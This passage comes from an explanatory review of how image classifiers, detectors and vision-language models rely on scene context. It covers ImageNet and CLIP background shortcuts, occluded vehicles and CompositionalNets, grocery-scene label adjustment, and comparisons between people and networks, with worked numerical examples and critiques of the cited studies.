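A simpler method, which gave images without the companion ten times the weight, reached 30.4 on those images but lowered the score on images with the companion to 60.8. Singh and colleagues therefore improved the trade-off between the two situations more than they improved recognition of isolated objects.

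Kim and colleagues mostly confirmed the result, measuring a rise from 23.9 to 28.1. In their tests, feature splitting alone scored 23.6 and the extra weight alone scored 24.0, so the method needs both. But on a dataset of animal attributes, they found a slight loss where Singh and colleagues had reported a gain.

### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, added an unexpected object instead of removing an expected one. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in a photograph of a living room. A leading detector of the time missed the elephant in some positions and labeled it a chair in another. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book it had previously found, and relabel a chair as a couch.

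To measure how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. They matched the detector's original boxes to its new boxes of the same class and counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below one half. This happened at 20.6% of positions. But the pasted object often covered part of something else, which could change a detection without any effect of context. Among positions where it covered none of the original detections, 4.5% were affected.

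Rosenfeld and colleagues consider several explanations for these distant effects. The pasted edges may confuse the detector, or it may have learned which objects usually appear together. The cause could also be a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression, which deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box. If the pasted object causes one box to disappear, other boxes that the missing box had suppressed can return, and the change can spread across the image.

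Rosenfeld and colleagues favour another explanation, *feature interference*, in which pixels that do not belong to an object affect how it is classified. A detector classifies an object using features from a rectangular box, and each feature also depends on pixels outside that box. In one photograph, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box did not change the label, but the detector labelled the cat correctly once the pixels inside the box that did not belong to it were blacked out too. When the researchers then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog".

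Random noise has no learned association with dogs, so this last error is not obviously a shortcut. Surroundings can change the network's answer because they predicted the label in training, or because the network mixes their features with the object's. Partial occlusion could make both problems worse, since the box around the object contains less of the object and more of whatever is covering it.

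### Ships on grass and cats in water

Searching for "ship" mostly returns ships on water, but search engines can also find ships on grass. *FOCUS* (Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) used such searches to collect about 21,000 natural photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Paid workers labelled the time of day, weather and location. Kattakinda and Feizi then decided which conditions were uncommon for each object, mainly by how few photographs showed the two together, and acknowledged that their choice of uncommon locations was partly subjective.

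The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the eight tested models lost when one condition was uncommon. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, did best overall.

| Model | Night | Uncommon weather | Uncommon location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 23 | 20 |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| CLIP | 0 | 17 | 15 |

Accuracy was 21.6 points lower for CLIP and 29.8 points lower for ResNet on photographs with at least one uncommon condition than on those with none. Some of this loss is unrelated to context, because fog, rain and snow make the object itself harder to see. The location column is therefore better evidence of context's effect.

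The scoring may also inflate the gaps. The models could choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and any answer that didn't correspond to one of the ten objects counted as wrong. ResNet-50 answered "seashore" for a photograph taken on open water, which is a reasonable description of the scene but not of the object. Calling a cat in water a brown bear was a clearer mistake.

Kattakinda and Feizi then retrained only the last layer of each model except CLIP on 70% of the photographs. On the remaining photographs, ViT-B/16 gained 40 points when one condition was uncommon and 56 when two were. The network apparently already contained much of the information about the object, as in the Waterbirds experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues. But retraining also trained the models to choose among only ten answers, so the gains can't be attributed solely to reduced reliance on context.

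### Removing the object and keeping the scene

If a classifier still names an object after someone erases it from the image, the surroundings are enough to produce the answer. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) introduced a dataset for this kind of test, built from 15 ImageNet classes with very strong spurious cues. The dataset includes an outline of each object, so researchers can erase the object, add noise to only the object or only the background, and check whether the parts of the image that most affect the answer lie inside the outline. The tests showed that classifiers relied on spurious features far more with these images than with those in RIVAL10, a comparison set made from more ordinary ImageNet classes.

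The objects in Hard ImageNet are also smaller and less central than those in RIVAL10. *Corner Cases* (2025) found a similar pattern in ImageNet, where background cues tend to be stronger when the object is small or off-centre. Background shortcuts may therefore be strongest in the training images where the object itself gives the least evidence of its class.

How much a disturbed background reduces accuracy depends on the model as well as the class. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports tests with noise added only to the background region serving as a spurious cue. Accuracy on images of loggerhead turtles changed as follows.

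| Model | Before noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 73.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 84.6% | 53.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 89.2% | 35.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 76.9% | 30.8 |

CLIP lost less than ResNet-50 but more than the other two. Results from one class are not enough to show which model is more robust, and noise beside an object may also disturb the features of the object itself, as it did with the cat in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study.

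*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses unaltered photographs that contain the spurious cue but not the object. A classifier that did not rely on the cue would score these photographs much lower than photographs of the class. Every model trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet was heavily influenced by the cues, even though the researchers had found these cues with a different kind of model. This suggests that the problem comes mainly from the training images.

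*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the images in each class by how strongly spurious cues appeared, then compared the accuracy of 89 models at the two ends of the ranking. Classes with a large accuracy gap in one model tended to have a large gap in others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

### The case for scale

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the best match. It can do this without further training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification.

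There is good reason to expect larger datasets to help. If 5% of a class's photographs break a correlation, a dataset of 5,000 contains 250 exceptions, while a dataset of 400 million could contain millions. A network can memorise 250 exceptions, but memorising millions is much harder, so it is more likely to learn the object. However, the exceptions still make up 5% of the average loss, so early in training they have no more influence than in the smaller dataset.

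CLIP has done well on tests based on ImageNet. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) examined whether this was because CLIP's enormous training set already contained images like those in the tests. The researchers removed training images that were more similar to the test images than any in ImageNet, then trained new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models that performed similarly on ordinary images.

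Size also seems to help within the CLIP family. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well CLIP models separate photographs of an object from photographs that contain only something associated with it. Larger versions did better, and CLIP was more robust to such correlations than classifiers with a last layer trained on labelled images. But the paper still reports more than 220 failure cases, some of which came not from context but from words with two meanings, such as "crane", or from text inside the image.

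CLIP can lose this robustness when someone adapts it to a new task. "Spuriosity Rankings" reports a significant drop in robustness after researchers kept CLIP's image features fixed and trained a new last layer on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced reliance on the background by retraining the last layer on balanced images, but here retraining brought some of that reliance back.

### The case against scale

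CLIP's performance on Waterbirds shows that web data contains the same kind of correlation. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP was not fitted to the Waterbirds training images, so the 95% correlation in those images cannot explain the difference. Another model, trained on only 12 million image-caption pairs, was less sensitive to the background.

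Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the usual tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, while CLIP may have learned different shortcuts. They collected natural photographs of animals in a dataset called CounterAnimal and divided them into two groups. The common group shows animals against typical backgrounds, and the counter group shows the same kinds of animals against plausible but less usual ones. CLIP models with various architectures and training sets did worse on the counter group.

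The same backgrounds had little effect on ImageNet models. On the project's website, titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the ImageNet models are more robust. They also argue mathematically that CLIP's training objective provides no extra protection from spurious features. This is plausible, because a snowy background can help match a photograph of a polar bear to its caption just as it can help predict the label "polar bear". But they also found that larger models and better training data reduced the problem, so their results partly support scaling as a remedy.

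CounterAnimal is weaker evidence against CLIP than it first appears. *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), a set of reading notes on the CounterAnimal paper, says the groups were chosen partly according to where CLIP succeeded and where it was likely to fail. ImageNet models would probably look more robust than CLIP on photographs chosen this way, even if they were no more robust in general.

Researchers have also questioned whether the background causes the gap. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a gap of more than 5 percentage points for every CLIP model tested. The researchers then isolated each animal from its background before classifying it. For two of the models, both trained on large, filtered collections, the gaps stayed almost unchanged at about 10 and 6 points, so the background could not have been the only cause.

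*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to differences in viewpoint, the size of the animal in the image, and confusion between similar species. The researchers found this by covering groups of related pixels and measuring how CLIP's answers changed. They then created a benchmark, COVAR, that systematically varies these factors for each kind of object, and tested 18 versions of CLIP on it. An animal in an unusual place may also be farther away or in a different pose, like the skateboard without a rider.

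CounterAnimal is still used despite these objections. *SwordBench* (2026) treats the drop as evidence that CLIP relies partly on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the photographs for a stricter test. A classifier learns to tell apart two similar birds, such as ptarmigan and prairie chickens, using photographs in which each species appears against only one kind of background. The test includes photographs in which this pairing is reversed. The background therefore predicts the species perfectly in training but is misleading in most of the test, although differences in pose and distance remain.

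Bersch and colleagues' experiment with pasted objects avoids many of these differences, and every network in it also lost accuracy when the scene was less related to the object. The evidence suggests that larger models and better data reduce reliance on context but do not remove it. The size of the remaining effect in natural photographs is uncertain because the main benchmark mixes context with other difficulties.

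### Models that answer questions about images

A *vision-language model* that answers questions can also report an object that isn't there. *SpurLens* (2025) measures both missed and invented objects. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, it prompts GPT-4 for 32 features that might be associated with the object. It then compares the model's accuracy on the 50 photographs where a feature is most evident and the 50 where it is least evident. To test for invented objects, it uses photographs of other classes and checks whether the model reports the absent object more often when the feature is present.

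For American alligators, the largest accuracy gap was 24.7 points in Llama 3.2, associated with lily pads, and 17.3 points in GPT-4o-mini, associated with water. For indigo buntings, the largest gaps were 6.7 and 4.7 points, respectively. These figures are probably too high, because each is the largest of 32 comparisons. If a model were right 90% of the time regardless of surroundings, and the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a largest gap of around 12 points. The alligator gaps exceed that, but many of the smaller gaps may be noise.

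Question-answering models can also use shortcuts in the wording of the question. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about road scenes. The study gave 12 models clear images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or a failed camera, and completely black images. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions, which asked how an object was moving and offered three answers.

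| | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did no better with the image than without it. Without the image, the models could still get some help from the question, which named the camera and gave the object's coordinates. For instance, a car at the edge of the front camera's view may be more likely to turn than one in the middle. The models could also choose the most common answer. In the driving dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the answer to about 78.6% of questions about the vehicle's own movement.

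Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to make the answers more balanced, but some imbalance may have remained. They found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" no matter how the image was damaged. If it did the same here, its score of exactly 50% in both conditions implies that "going ahead" was still the correct answer to half the perception questions. The fair baseline for GPT-4o would then be 50%, not the 33% expected from random guessing.

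At least one model, Qwen2-VL 72B, must have been using the images, because its score fell 36.5 points when they were replaced with black ones. Its score on the black images was worse than guessing, but a model can also score that low by declining to answer, which would be the right response to a black image.

On the damaged images, people's accuracy fell considerably, while most models' scores hardly changed. The black-image results suggest that some models' scores stayed stable because little of their accuracy depended on the image. Someone reading a leaderboard could mistake this stability for robustness to bad weather and broken cameras. The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores do not represent the best current systems, but comparison with a black image is still useful for testing newer models, including how they judge distance.

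When Xie and colleagues also mentioned the damage in the question, most models' accuracy fell, and some replied that they could not determine how the object was moving. LLaVA-1.5 could often identify the type of weather or motion blur when asked directly, but this did not change its answers about the traffic. In a car, a warning that the image is unusable would be safer than a plausible guess, but these models rarely gave such a warning unless the question mentioned the damage.

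## Partly hidden vehicles: context and the detection threshold

In the photographs of skis, ships and turtles, most of the object was usually visible. When most of an object is covered, the image contains less evidence of the object itself, but the surroundings stay in view. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* that this leads to false alarms as well as misses. A mostly hidden object gets a low score, so a detector can find it only with a lower threshold. Context then supplies more of the score needed for a detection, and the detector may report objects in empty places that look suitable. In their example, a detector adjusted to find a heavily hidden car also reports an aeroplane in an empty patch of sky.

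### The threshold argument in numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a detector adds the evidence from an object to the evidence from its context and reports an object when the total is at least 4. A fully visible object contributes 6 and its usual context contributes 2. An empty patch can also look slightly like the object by chance, for example because it contains a shadow shaped like a wheel arch.

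| Case | Object | Context | Total | Threshold 4 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible, usual context | 6.0 | +2 | 8.0 | found | found |
| 20% visible, usual context | 1.2 | +2 | 3.2 | missed | found |
| Empty patch, usual context | 1.0 | +2 | 3.0 | no report | false alarm |
| 20% visible, unusual context | 1.2 | −2 | −0.8 | missed | missed |

Context supplies a quarter of the visible object's score but over 60% of the hidden object's. With the threshold lowered to 3, the network detects the hidden object in its usual place but also produces a false alarm.

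Suppose the chance evidence in empty patches follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a threshold of 4, an empty patch in the usual context causes a false alarm if its chance evidence is at least 2, which happens in about 2.3% of such patches. At a threshold of 3, chance evidence of 1 is enough, and the false alarm rate rises to 15.9%. An empty patch in an unusual context would need at least 5, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. Nearly all false alarms therefore occur where the object would normally be.

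The last row of the table shows the worst case, a hidden object in an unusual place. The detector would find it only if the threshold dropped to −0.8, which is impractical because the detector would then also report objects in over 99% of the empty patches in the usual context.

Real detectors don't necessarily add up evidence as this example does, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds images were close to such a sum. The example also assumes that an object with 20% of its surface visible provides 20% of the evidence it would if fully visible. In an ordinary network it may provide less, because whatever covers the object can count as evidence against the object being there.

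### How a CompositionalNet scores a hidden object

Wang and colleagues built their detector on the CompositionalNet, a network designed to limit how much an object's score drops when parts of the object are covered. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the design in detail.

The first layers come from an ordinary convolutional network, which turns the image into a coarse grid with a list of features at each position. The method groups similar feature lists from the training images into clusters. Many clusters correspond to recognisable parts, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus, although nobody labelled any parts.

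For each class, the network then learns where to expect each part. A car seen from the side should have wheels near the bottom left and bottom right. A car seen from the front looks different, so each class has four of these templates, which roughly correspond to different viewpoints. At grid position i, a template measures how well the features f_i fit the object:

E_i = Σ_k α_(i,k) × p(f_i | part k),

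where α_(i,k) is the weight the template gives to part k at that position, and p is high when the features point in nearly the same direction as the centre of that part's cluster.

A separate occluder model measures how well the same features fit ordinary image content. It learns from photographs that contain none of the target objects, and it has no expectations about position. Call its value O_i. At every position, the network uses whichever explanation fits better:

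score = Σ_i max(log E_i, log O_i).

In another invented example, a template has ten positions. Under the object template, a visible part that matches scores −1, a covered part −8 and plain background −6. The occluder model scores −3 anywhere. The fully visible object scores −10. With eight positions covered, the object template alone gives −66, which is worse than the −60 of an empty patch of background. If each position takes the higher of its object and occluder scores, the hidden object scores −26 and the empty patch −30. The fully visible object now scores 20 above the empty patch and the hidden one 4 above it, so the lead is proportional to the share of the object that is visible.

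To detect objects, the network slides its templates over the grid to find the position where the object's centre fits best. It uses additional templates to estimate two opposite corners of the bounding box, so a visible front wheel can help place the far corner of a car even if a hedge covers that corner.

### Separating the object from its context

An ordinary CompositionalNet learns its templates from images that include some of the object's surroundings, so an aeroplane template also contains sky. If something covers most of the aeroplane, the template still matches the sky around it, but it also matches sky anywhere else.

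Wang and colleagues split each template into an object part and a context part. At each position,

fit = ω × (fit to the context) + (1 − ω) × (fit to the object).

A person sets ω before testing. At 0.5 the two parts count equally, which gives the original CompositionalNet, and at 0 the network ignores context.

The network has to learn which features belong to the object and which to its context. Everything outside the boxes drawn around the training objects is context, but the boxes also contain some context, such as the sky in the corners of a box around an aeroplane. The method therefore clusters features from outside the boxes and treats any feature inside a box as context if it is similar enough to one of these clusters.

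### How the tests grade occlusion

Wang and colleagues made their first test set from photographs of the six kinds of vehicle in PASCAL3D+. They pasted people, animals and plants from COCO photographs over the vehicles, covering 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of each vehicle's area. Separately, they varied how much of the surroundings the pasted objects covered, up to 60%. The second test set contains real COCO photographs in which something hides part of a vehicle. Its "heavy" group begins at only 20–40% hidden, according to the levels Kortylewski and colleagues give for the same results.

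The comparison detector, Faster R-CNN, first uses a proposal network to suggest boxes that may contain objects, then labels them with a classifier. The table gives the percentage of COCO vehicles for which each detector's most confident box had the right class and overlapped the true box by more than half the area the two boxes cover together. All the detectors were trained on PASCAL3D+ images.

| Detector | Least hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
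|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 59.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with pasted occluders | 82.5 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| CompositionalNet, ω = 0.5 | 81.6 | 70.8 | 51.7 | 40.4 |
| CompositionalNet, ω = 0.2 | 86.8 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| CompositionalNet, ω = 0 | 89.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 54.4 |

On the most heavily hidden vehicles, the context-aware network with ω = 0.2 scored 35 percentage points higher than Faster R-CNN. On the PASCAL3D+ images where both the vehicle and its surroundings were most covered, it scored 68.2% and Faster R-CNN scored 27.0%, a difference of 41 points.

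Only part of these gains came from controlling context. On the PASCAL3D+ images, replacing the classifier in Faster R-CNN with a CompositionalNet raised the score from 27.0% to 46.9%. Replacing the proposal network with voting for the corners of the box raised it to 59.8%, and lowering ω from 0.5 to 0.2 added the last 8.4 points. On the COCO photographs, lowering ω accounted for 19.2 points of the 35-point gain. Without this change, the CompositionalNet did worse on the most heavily hidden vehicles than a Faster R-CNN trained on images with pasted occluders.

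The COCO figures for the most hidden vehicles also come from very few photographs. Every score in that column is a multiple of 1/57, so the group probably contained 57 images. If so, a gain of 35 points means 20 more vehicles were found.

### What changing ω reveals

The best evidence for the threshold argument is that context lowered scores more when more of the vehicle was hidden. On the PASCAL3D+ images, lowering ω from 0.5 to 0.2 added 0.9 points for fully visible vehicles. As pasted objects hid more of the vehicle, the gains, averaged over the three levels of covered surroundings, rose from 2.1 to 4.1 to 8.9 points. On the COCO photographs, the gains also rose as more of the vehicle was hidden, from 5.2 to 19.2 points. Because changing ω changes how much the network uses context, these results show that the original CompositionalNet relied on context and that this lowered its scores.

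The gain disappeared when a proposal network supplied the boxes. The average score was then 60.0% with ω at 0.5 and 59.6% with ω at 0. Context apparently harms detection mainly when the detector has to search the whole image for the object, as the example of the aeroplane in the sky would suggest.

Keeping a little context sometimes worked better than removing it completely. In the COCO photographs, ω = 0 gave the highest score for the least hidden vehicles, but ω = 0.2 did better in the other three groups. The 5.2-point difference for the most hidden vehicles amounts to only about three images, although the difference was similar in the 40–60% group. On the PASCAL3D+ images with 60–80% of the vehicle hidden, the two settings scored almost the same. A little context may help with hidden objects in real scenes, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that weighting context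 and object equally gave context too much influence.

Scores fell when pasted objects covered more of the surroundings. Wang and colleagues also took this as evidence that context is valuable, but their own results make that doubtful. With 60–80% of the vehicle hidden, covering more of the surroundings lowered scores by about 2.0 points for the version with ω = 0.5 and by 5.2 for the version that ignored context. That version had no context evidence to lose, so the pasted objects must have interfered in some other way.

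A more serious problem for the threshold argument is that Wang and colleagues never counted false alarms. They scored only the most confident box in each image, and on the COCO photographs they set Faster R-CNN's threshold to zero so that it would always output one. If context led the detector to put that box where there was no vehicle, they counted the vehicle as missed, which is related to a false alarm but not the same. A detector in use may report several boxes per image at a fixed threshold, and these results don't show how many of them would be wrong.

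The tests also contain no set of vehicles in unusual places, so the last row of the illustration remains untested. ω exists only in CompositionalNets, so the experiments do not show directly that Faster R-CNN relies more on context when an object is hidden. They also do not measure harm in use.

### Limits of CompositionalNets

Kortylewski and colleagues found that the templates work only when they line up with the object. Boxes from a proposal network worked badly with the templates because these boxes tend to cover only the object's visible part, so they are not centred on the whole object. Four viewpoints per class were enough for cars and buses, which mostly turn around one axis, but fitted aeroplanes less well.

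The CompositionalNet's advantage also shrank with more object classes. Kortylewski and colleagues compared it with a standard network trained on images with random squares blanked out, testing both on ImageNet objects that were 60–80% hidden. With 25 classes, the CompositionalNet scored 29.1% and the standard network 20.7%. With 100 classes, the scores were 16.0% and 10.5%, and the standard network did better on unobstructed objects, scoring 97.1% against 94.2%.

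Standard networks improved greatly when their training images included partly hidden objects. On COCO images of vehicles that were 60–80% hidden, adding pasted occluders to the training images raised the accuracy of ResNeXt, a convolutional network, from 73.9% to 89.0%. The best CompositionalNet reached 91.8%, which is about two more correct images out of 73. These classification tests used images cropped closely around the vehicle, which left little context to mislead the networks, so a large part of the difficulty with hidden objects must have causes other than misleading context.

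### Groceries and litter: adding context back

King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, took the opposite approach and gave the scene more influence. They used photographs of ten grocery items around a home, often obscured by other objects, shadows or poor light. They also used part of TACO, a collection of photographs of outdoor litter. Their baseline was YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a single pass.

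One of their methods keeps YOLO's boxes but adjusts the labels. A second network identifies the scene, such as a cupboard, counter or refrigerator. The method then chooses the label with the highest value of

P(label | box) × P(label | scene),

where the first probability comes from YOLO and the second from counting how often each item appears in that scene. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of object evidence and context evidence, as in the illustration above.

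The other method trains a separate detector for each scene and uses the one that matches the photograph's scene. It needs training images that show the scenes, so King and colleagues could not use it with images of isolated items. The table gives the percentage of objects labeled correctly.

| Training images | YOLO | Adjusted labels | Separate detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured groceries | 70.3 | 71.0 | 85.5 |
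| Unobscured groceries | 51.1 | 57.4 | not tested |
| Both | 79.2 | 81.1 | not tested |
| Litter | 29.7 | 28.6 | 37.9 |

Adjusting the labels helped most when YOLO's training data contained no obscured objects. The 0.7-point gain in the first row probably amounts to one object, since the test set seems to have contained about 140.

The larger gain from separate detectors is hard to interpret. The share of chowder cans labelled correctly rose from 68.2% to 82.4%, but these percentages correspond to 15 of 22 cans and 14 of 17. King and colleagues apparently did not score the two methods on the same objects, and a can that a detector failed to find may have dropped out of its score. Total precision (the share of reports that are correct) and total recall (the share of objects found and labelled correctly) are also equal for all the YOLO-based methods. This would happen if the researchers scored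 only detections they could pair with an object, in which case they did not count false alarms in empty places either.

King and colleagues also tested the context-aware CompositionalNet on the groceries, and it scored about 9%, roughly what guessing among ten items would give. They suggest that it could not cope with crowded scenes, because earlier tests had mostly shown single objects. The method failed on these photographs, but the result is weak evidence about the value of context.

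### Was the link between object and scene the same in training and test?

For the groceries, it almost certainly was. All the obscured photographs came from one home, so the same shelves and household habits appeared in training and test. Soy milk cartons appeared only in the refrigerator, and cans of chowder were never there.

In the experiment with unobscured training images, those images showed the items in isolation, with no cupboards or refrigerators to count. The scene frequencies presumably came from the obscured photographs, which also supplied the test images. If King and colleagues did not set some of these photographs aside for counting, the adjustment used information from the test images.

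The frequencies also show what would happen in another home. Suppose YOLO gives a partly hidden can a probability of 0.6 of being chowder and 0.2 of being Diet Coke. On a counter, where chowder makes up 16.8% of the objects and Diet Coke 8.4%, multiplying each probability by the object's frequency gives 0.101 for chowder and 0.017 for Diet Coke, so the label is chowder. In the refrigerator, where the frequencies are 0% and 12.8%, the results are 0 and 0.026, so the label becomes Diet Coke. Even a fully visible can of chowder would get the wrong label there, however certain YOLO was, because chowder's frequency is zero. Adding a small number to every count would keep chowder from being ruled out automatically.

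Some of the harm appeared even in the original setting. With unobscured training images, adjusting the labels raised recall for chowder from 62.7% to 80.4% but lowered precision from 45.7% to 36.9%, so part of the gain in recall came from labeling more images as chowder, including images of other things.

On the litter photographs, the adjustment slightly lowered the overall score. The scene does little to identify the type of litter, because plastic bags make up between 25% and 32% of the objects whether the background is pavement, vegetation or sand. The formula also counts each object's frequency twice, which favours common objects. YOLO's probability already reflects that frequency, so Bayes' rule requires dividing by it before using the scene, but the formula doesn't. The double counting probably explains why recall rose slightly for plastic bags and fell from 25% to zero for cups.

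### Bars in the colours of the scene

King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) tested a more limited kind of context in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*. They drew bars across 80 objects, using black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the surrounding scene. Older convolutional networks did best with scene-coloured bars and worst with black ones. People did slightly worse with scene-coloured bars than with black ones (85.5% against 87.4%), as did most of the transformers, a newer type of network.

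The researchers suggest that contextual colours help the older networks recognise the object. But the bars add no information about the scene that isn't already in the rest of the picture. Black bars may simply create harsh edges unlike anything in the training images. This experiment is therefore only weak evidence that context helps recognition.

### When context helps and when it harms

Context is most useful for choosing between possible labels after a detector has found something. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, describes people using the surroundings this way to work out what a partly hidden object might be. Networks can do something similar even when the object is gone. When Bersch and colleagues erased objects from photographs, about a quarter of the networks' wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing one, compared with about 3% by chance.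 The surroundings narrow the possibilities but are often not enough to identify the object. In the grocery experiments too, most of the errors that remained after the adjustment were confusions between items from the same scene.

Deciding whether an object is present is harder, because empty places nearby share its context. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (2017) describes a related problem with badly placed boxes. A box that covers half a car and half the road has the same favourable context as a correct one, so raising the scores of detections in that context also raises the scores of these errors.

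In the illustration, context reduces false alarms when the object's usual surroundings fill only part of the image. A detector without context would need a threshold of 1.2 to find the object that is 20% visible in its usual place, and about 11.5% of all empty patches would pass. With context and a threshold of 3.2, the same share of empty patches passes in the usual surroundings, but almost none pass elsewhere. If the usual surroundings fill a tenth of the image, false alarms fall by about nine-tenths. If they fill the whole image, as a road may for a traffic camera, context adds 2 to every patch's score and the number of false alarms stays the same. Context evidence also varies from patch to patch, and a detector that gives it too much weight can report a car on an empty stretch of road that looks especially typical.

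All of this assumes that the object is in its usual place. When it is not, context makes a hidden object harder to find and can lead a model to report a different one. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, who tested vision-language models on objects in unexpected scenes. The models recognised these objects less well and named absent objects that would have suited the scene.

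The best weight for context therefore depends on how much of the object is visible and how reliable the link between context and object is where people use the detector. Wang and colleagues used one value of ω for every image in a test. A CompositionalNet already estimates which parts of an object are hidden, so it could give context more weight when little of the object is visible. The detector might then find more half-hidden cars on roads, but it would also be more likely to miss one in a field.

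## People and networks compared on occluded objects: other explanations

Misleading context explains only part of networks' difficulty with occluded objects. Standard networks also performed poorly on the mostly hidden vehicles in Kortylewski and colleagues' closely cropped images, which showed little context.

Four main explanations other than a learned spurious correlation could account for a network's failure on occluded objects. The simplest is that too little of the object is visible for anyone to identify it. Another is that occluded objects are too rare in the training images for the network to learn which parts are enough to identify an object. The occluder may also corrupt the network's representation of the object by mixing its own features with the object's, as when a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Finally, the network may detect parts without combining them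 into a whole, so that it treats two wheels and a bumper in the right places as no stronger evidence of a car than the same parts scattered about.

| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| Too little information | People fail on the same images |
| Too few occluded examples | Training on occluded images closes the gap |
| Corruption by the occluder | A real object does more harm than a grey patch of the same size |
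| Parts not combined | Rearranging the visible parts makes little difference |
| Context shortcut | Changing the surroundings changes the answer, and errors match what the surroundings suggest |

The explanations overlap. If nearly every car in the training images shows its wheels, the rule that an object without visible wheels is not a car fits the data but fails when a hedge covers the wheels. That rule rests on a spurious correlation as defined here, although it comes from a lack of occluded examples rather than from context. An occluder can also corrupt the network's representation because its texture was correlated with another class in training.

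### Vehicles behind animals and furniture

Comparing networks with people tests the first explanation, because an image must contain enough information if people can identify the object in it. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019), Zhu, Tang and colleagues compared people and networks on 500 photographs of vehicles. Each vehicle had two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted over it. In 77% of the photographs, these objects covered 60–80% of the vehicle.

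The networks learned from 4,049 unobstructed photographs and chose among aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car and motorbike. Twenty-five people recruited online typed a name for the object inside a red box. They had unlimited time and did not know that the object was always one of those five vehicles.

| | Unobstructed | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
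| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| AlexNet with a memory | 77.7% | 46.0% |
| Part-voting model | 92.9% | 67.0% |

The figure for people is too high because it leaves out 5,359 of the 24,700 usable answers, which matched either none of the five vehicles or more than one. Counting all of these as wrong would lower people's accuracy to about 73%, still above every network. That would be too harsh, since some of the answers were probably vague rather than wrong, and the networks could only choose among the five. People also had the red box to show them where to look.

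The original backgrounds probably did not cause the networks' errors. The pasted objects covered the vehicles but left much of the scene around them unchanged, so a network that associated aeroplanes with sky would still have had a useful cue. The occluders could have introduced misleading associations, although the networks could not answer "cat" or "sofa".

The "memory" in the table is a Hopfield network, which stores the features of whole objects and moves an incomplete set of features towards a stored one. When Zhu and colleagues covered objects with uniform masks, the memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8%. When they covered them with pasted objects, it lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 46.0%. They suggest that a uniform mask mostly suppresses features, while a real object adds wrong ones that the memory cannot repair. These results are only weak evidence that real objects corrupt the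 features, because the memory also lowered accuracy on unobstructed vehicles, from 85.4% to 77.7%.

### Combining parts into a whole

The part-voting model tests the fourth explanation more directly. In its first stage, small image patterns count as votes for a larger part, such as a tail light or a licence plate, if they appear in suitable positions around it. The second stage divides the image into grids of 4×4, 2×2 and 1×1 cells and records the strongest evidence for each part in each cell. A final layer learns where the parts usually are on each vehicle, so a licence plate near the bottom of the image counts as evidence for a bus.

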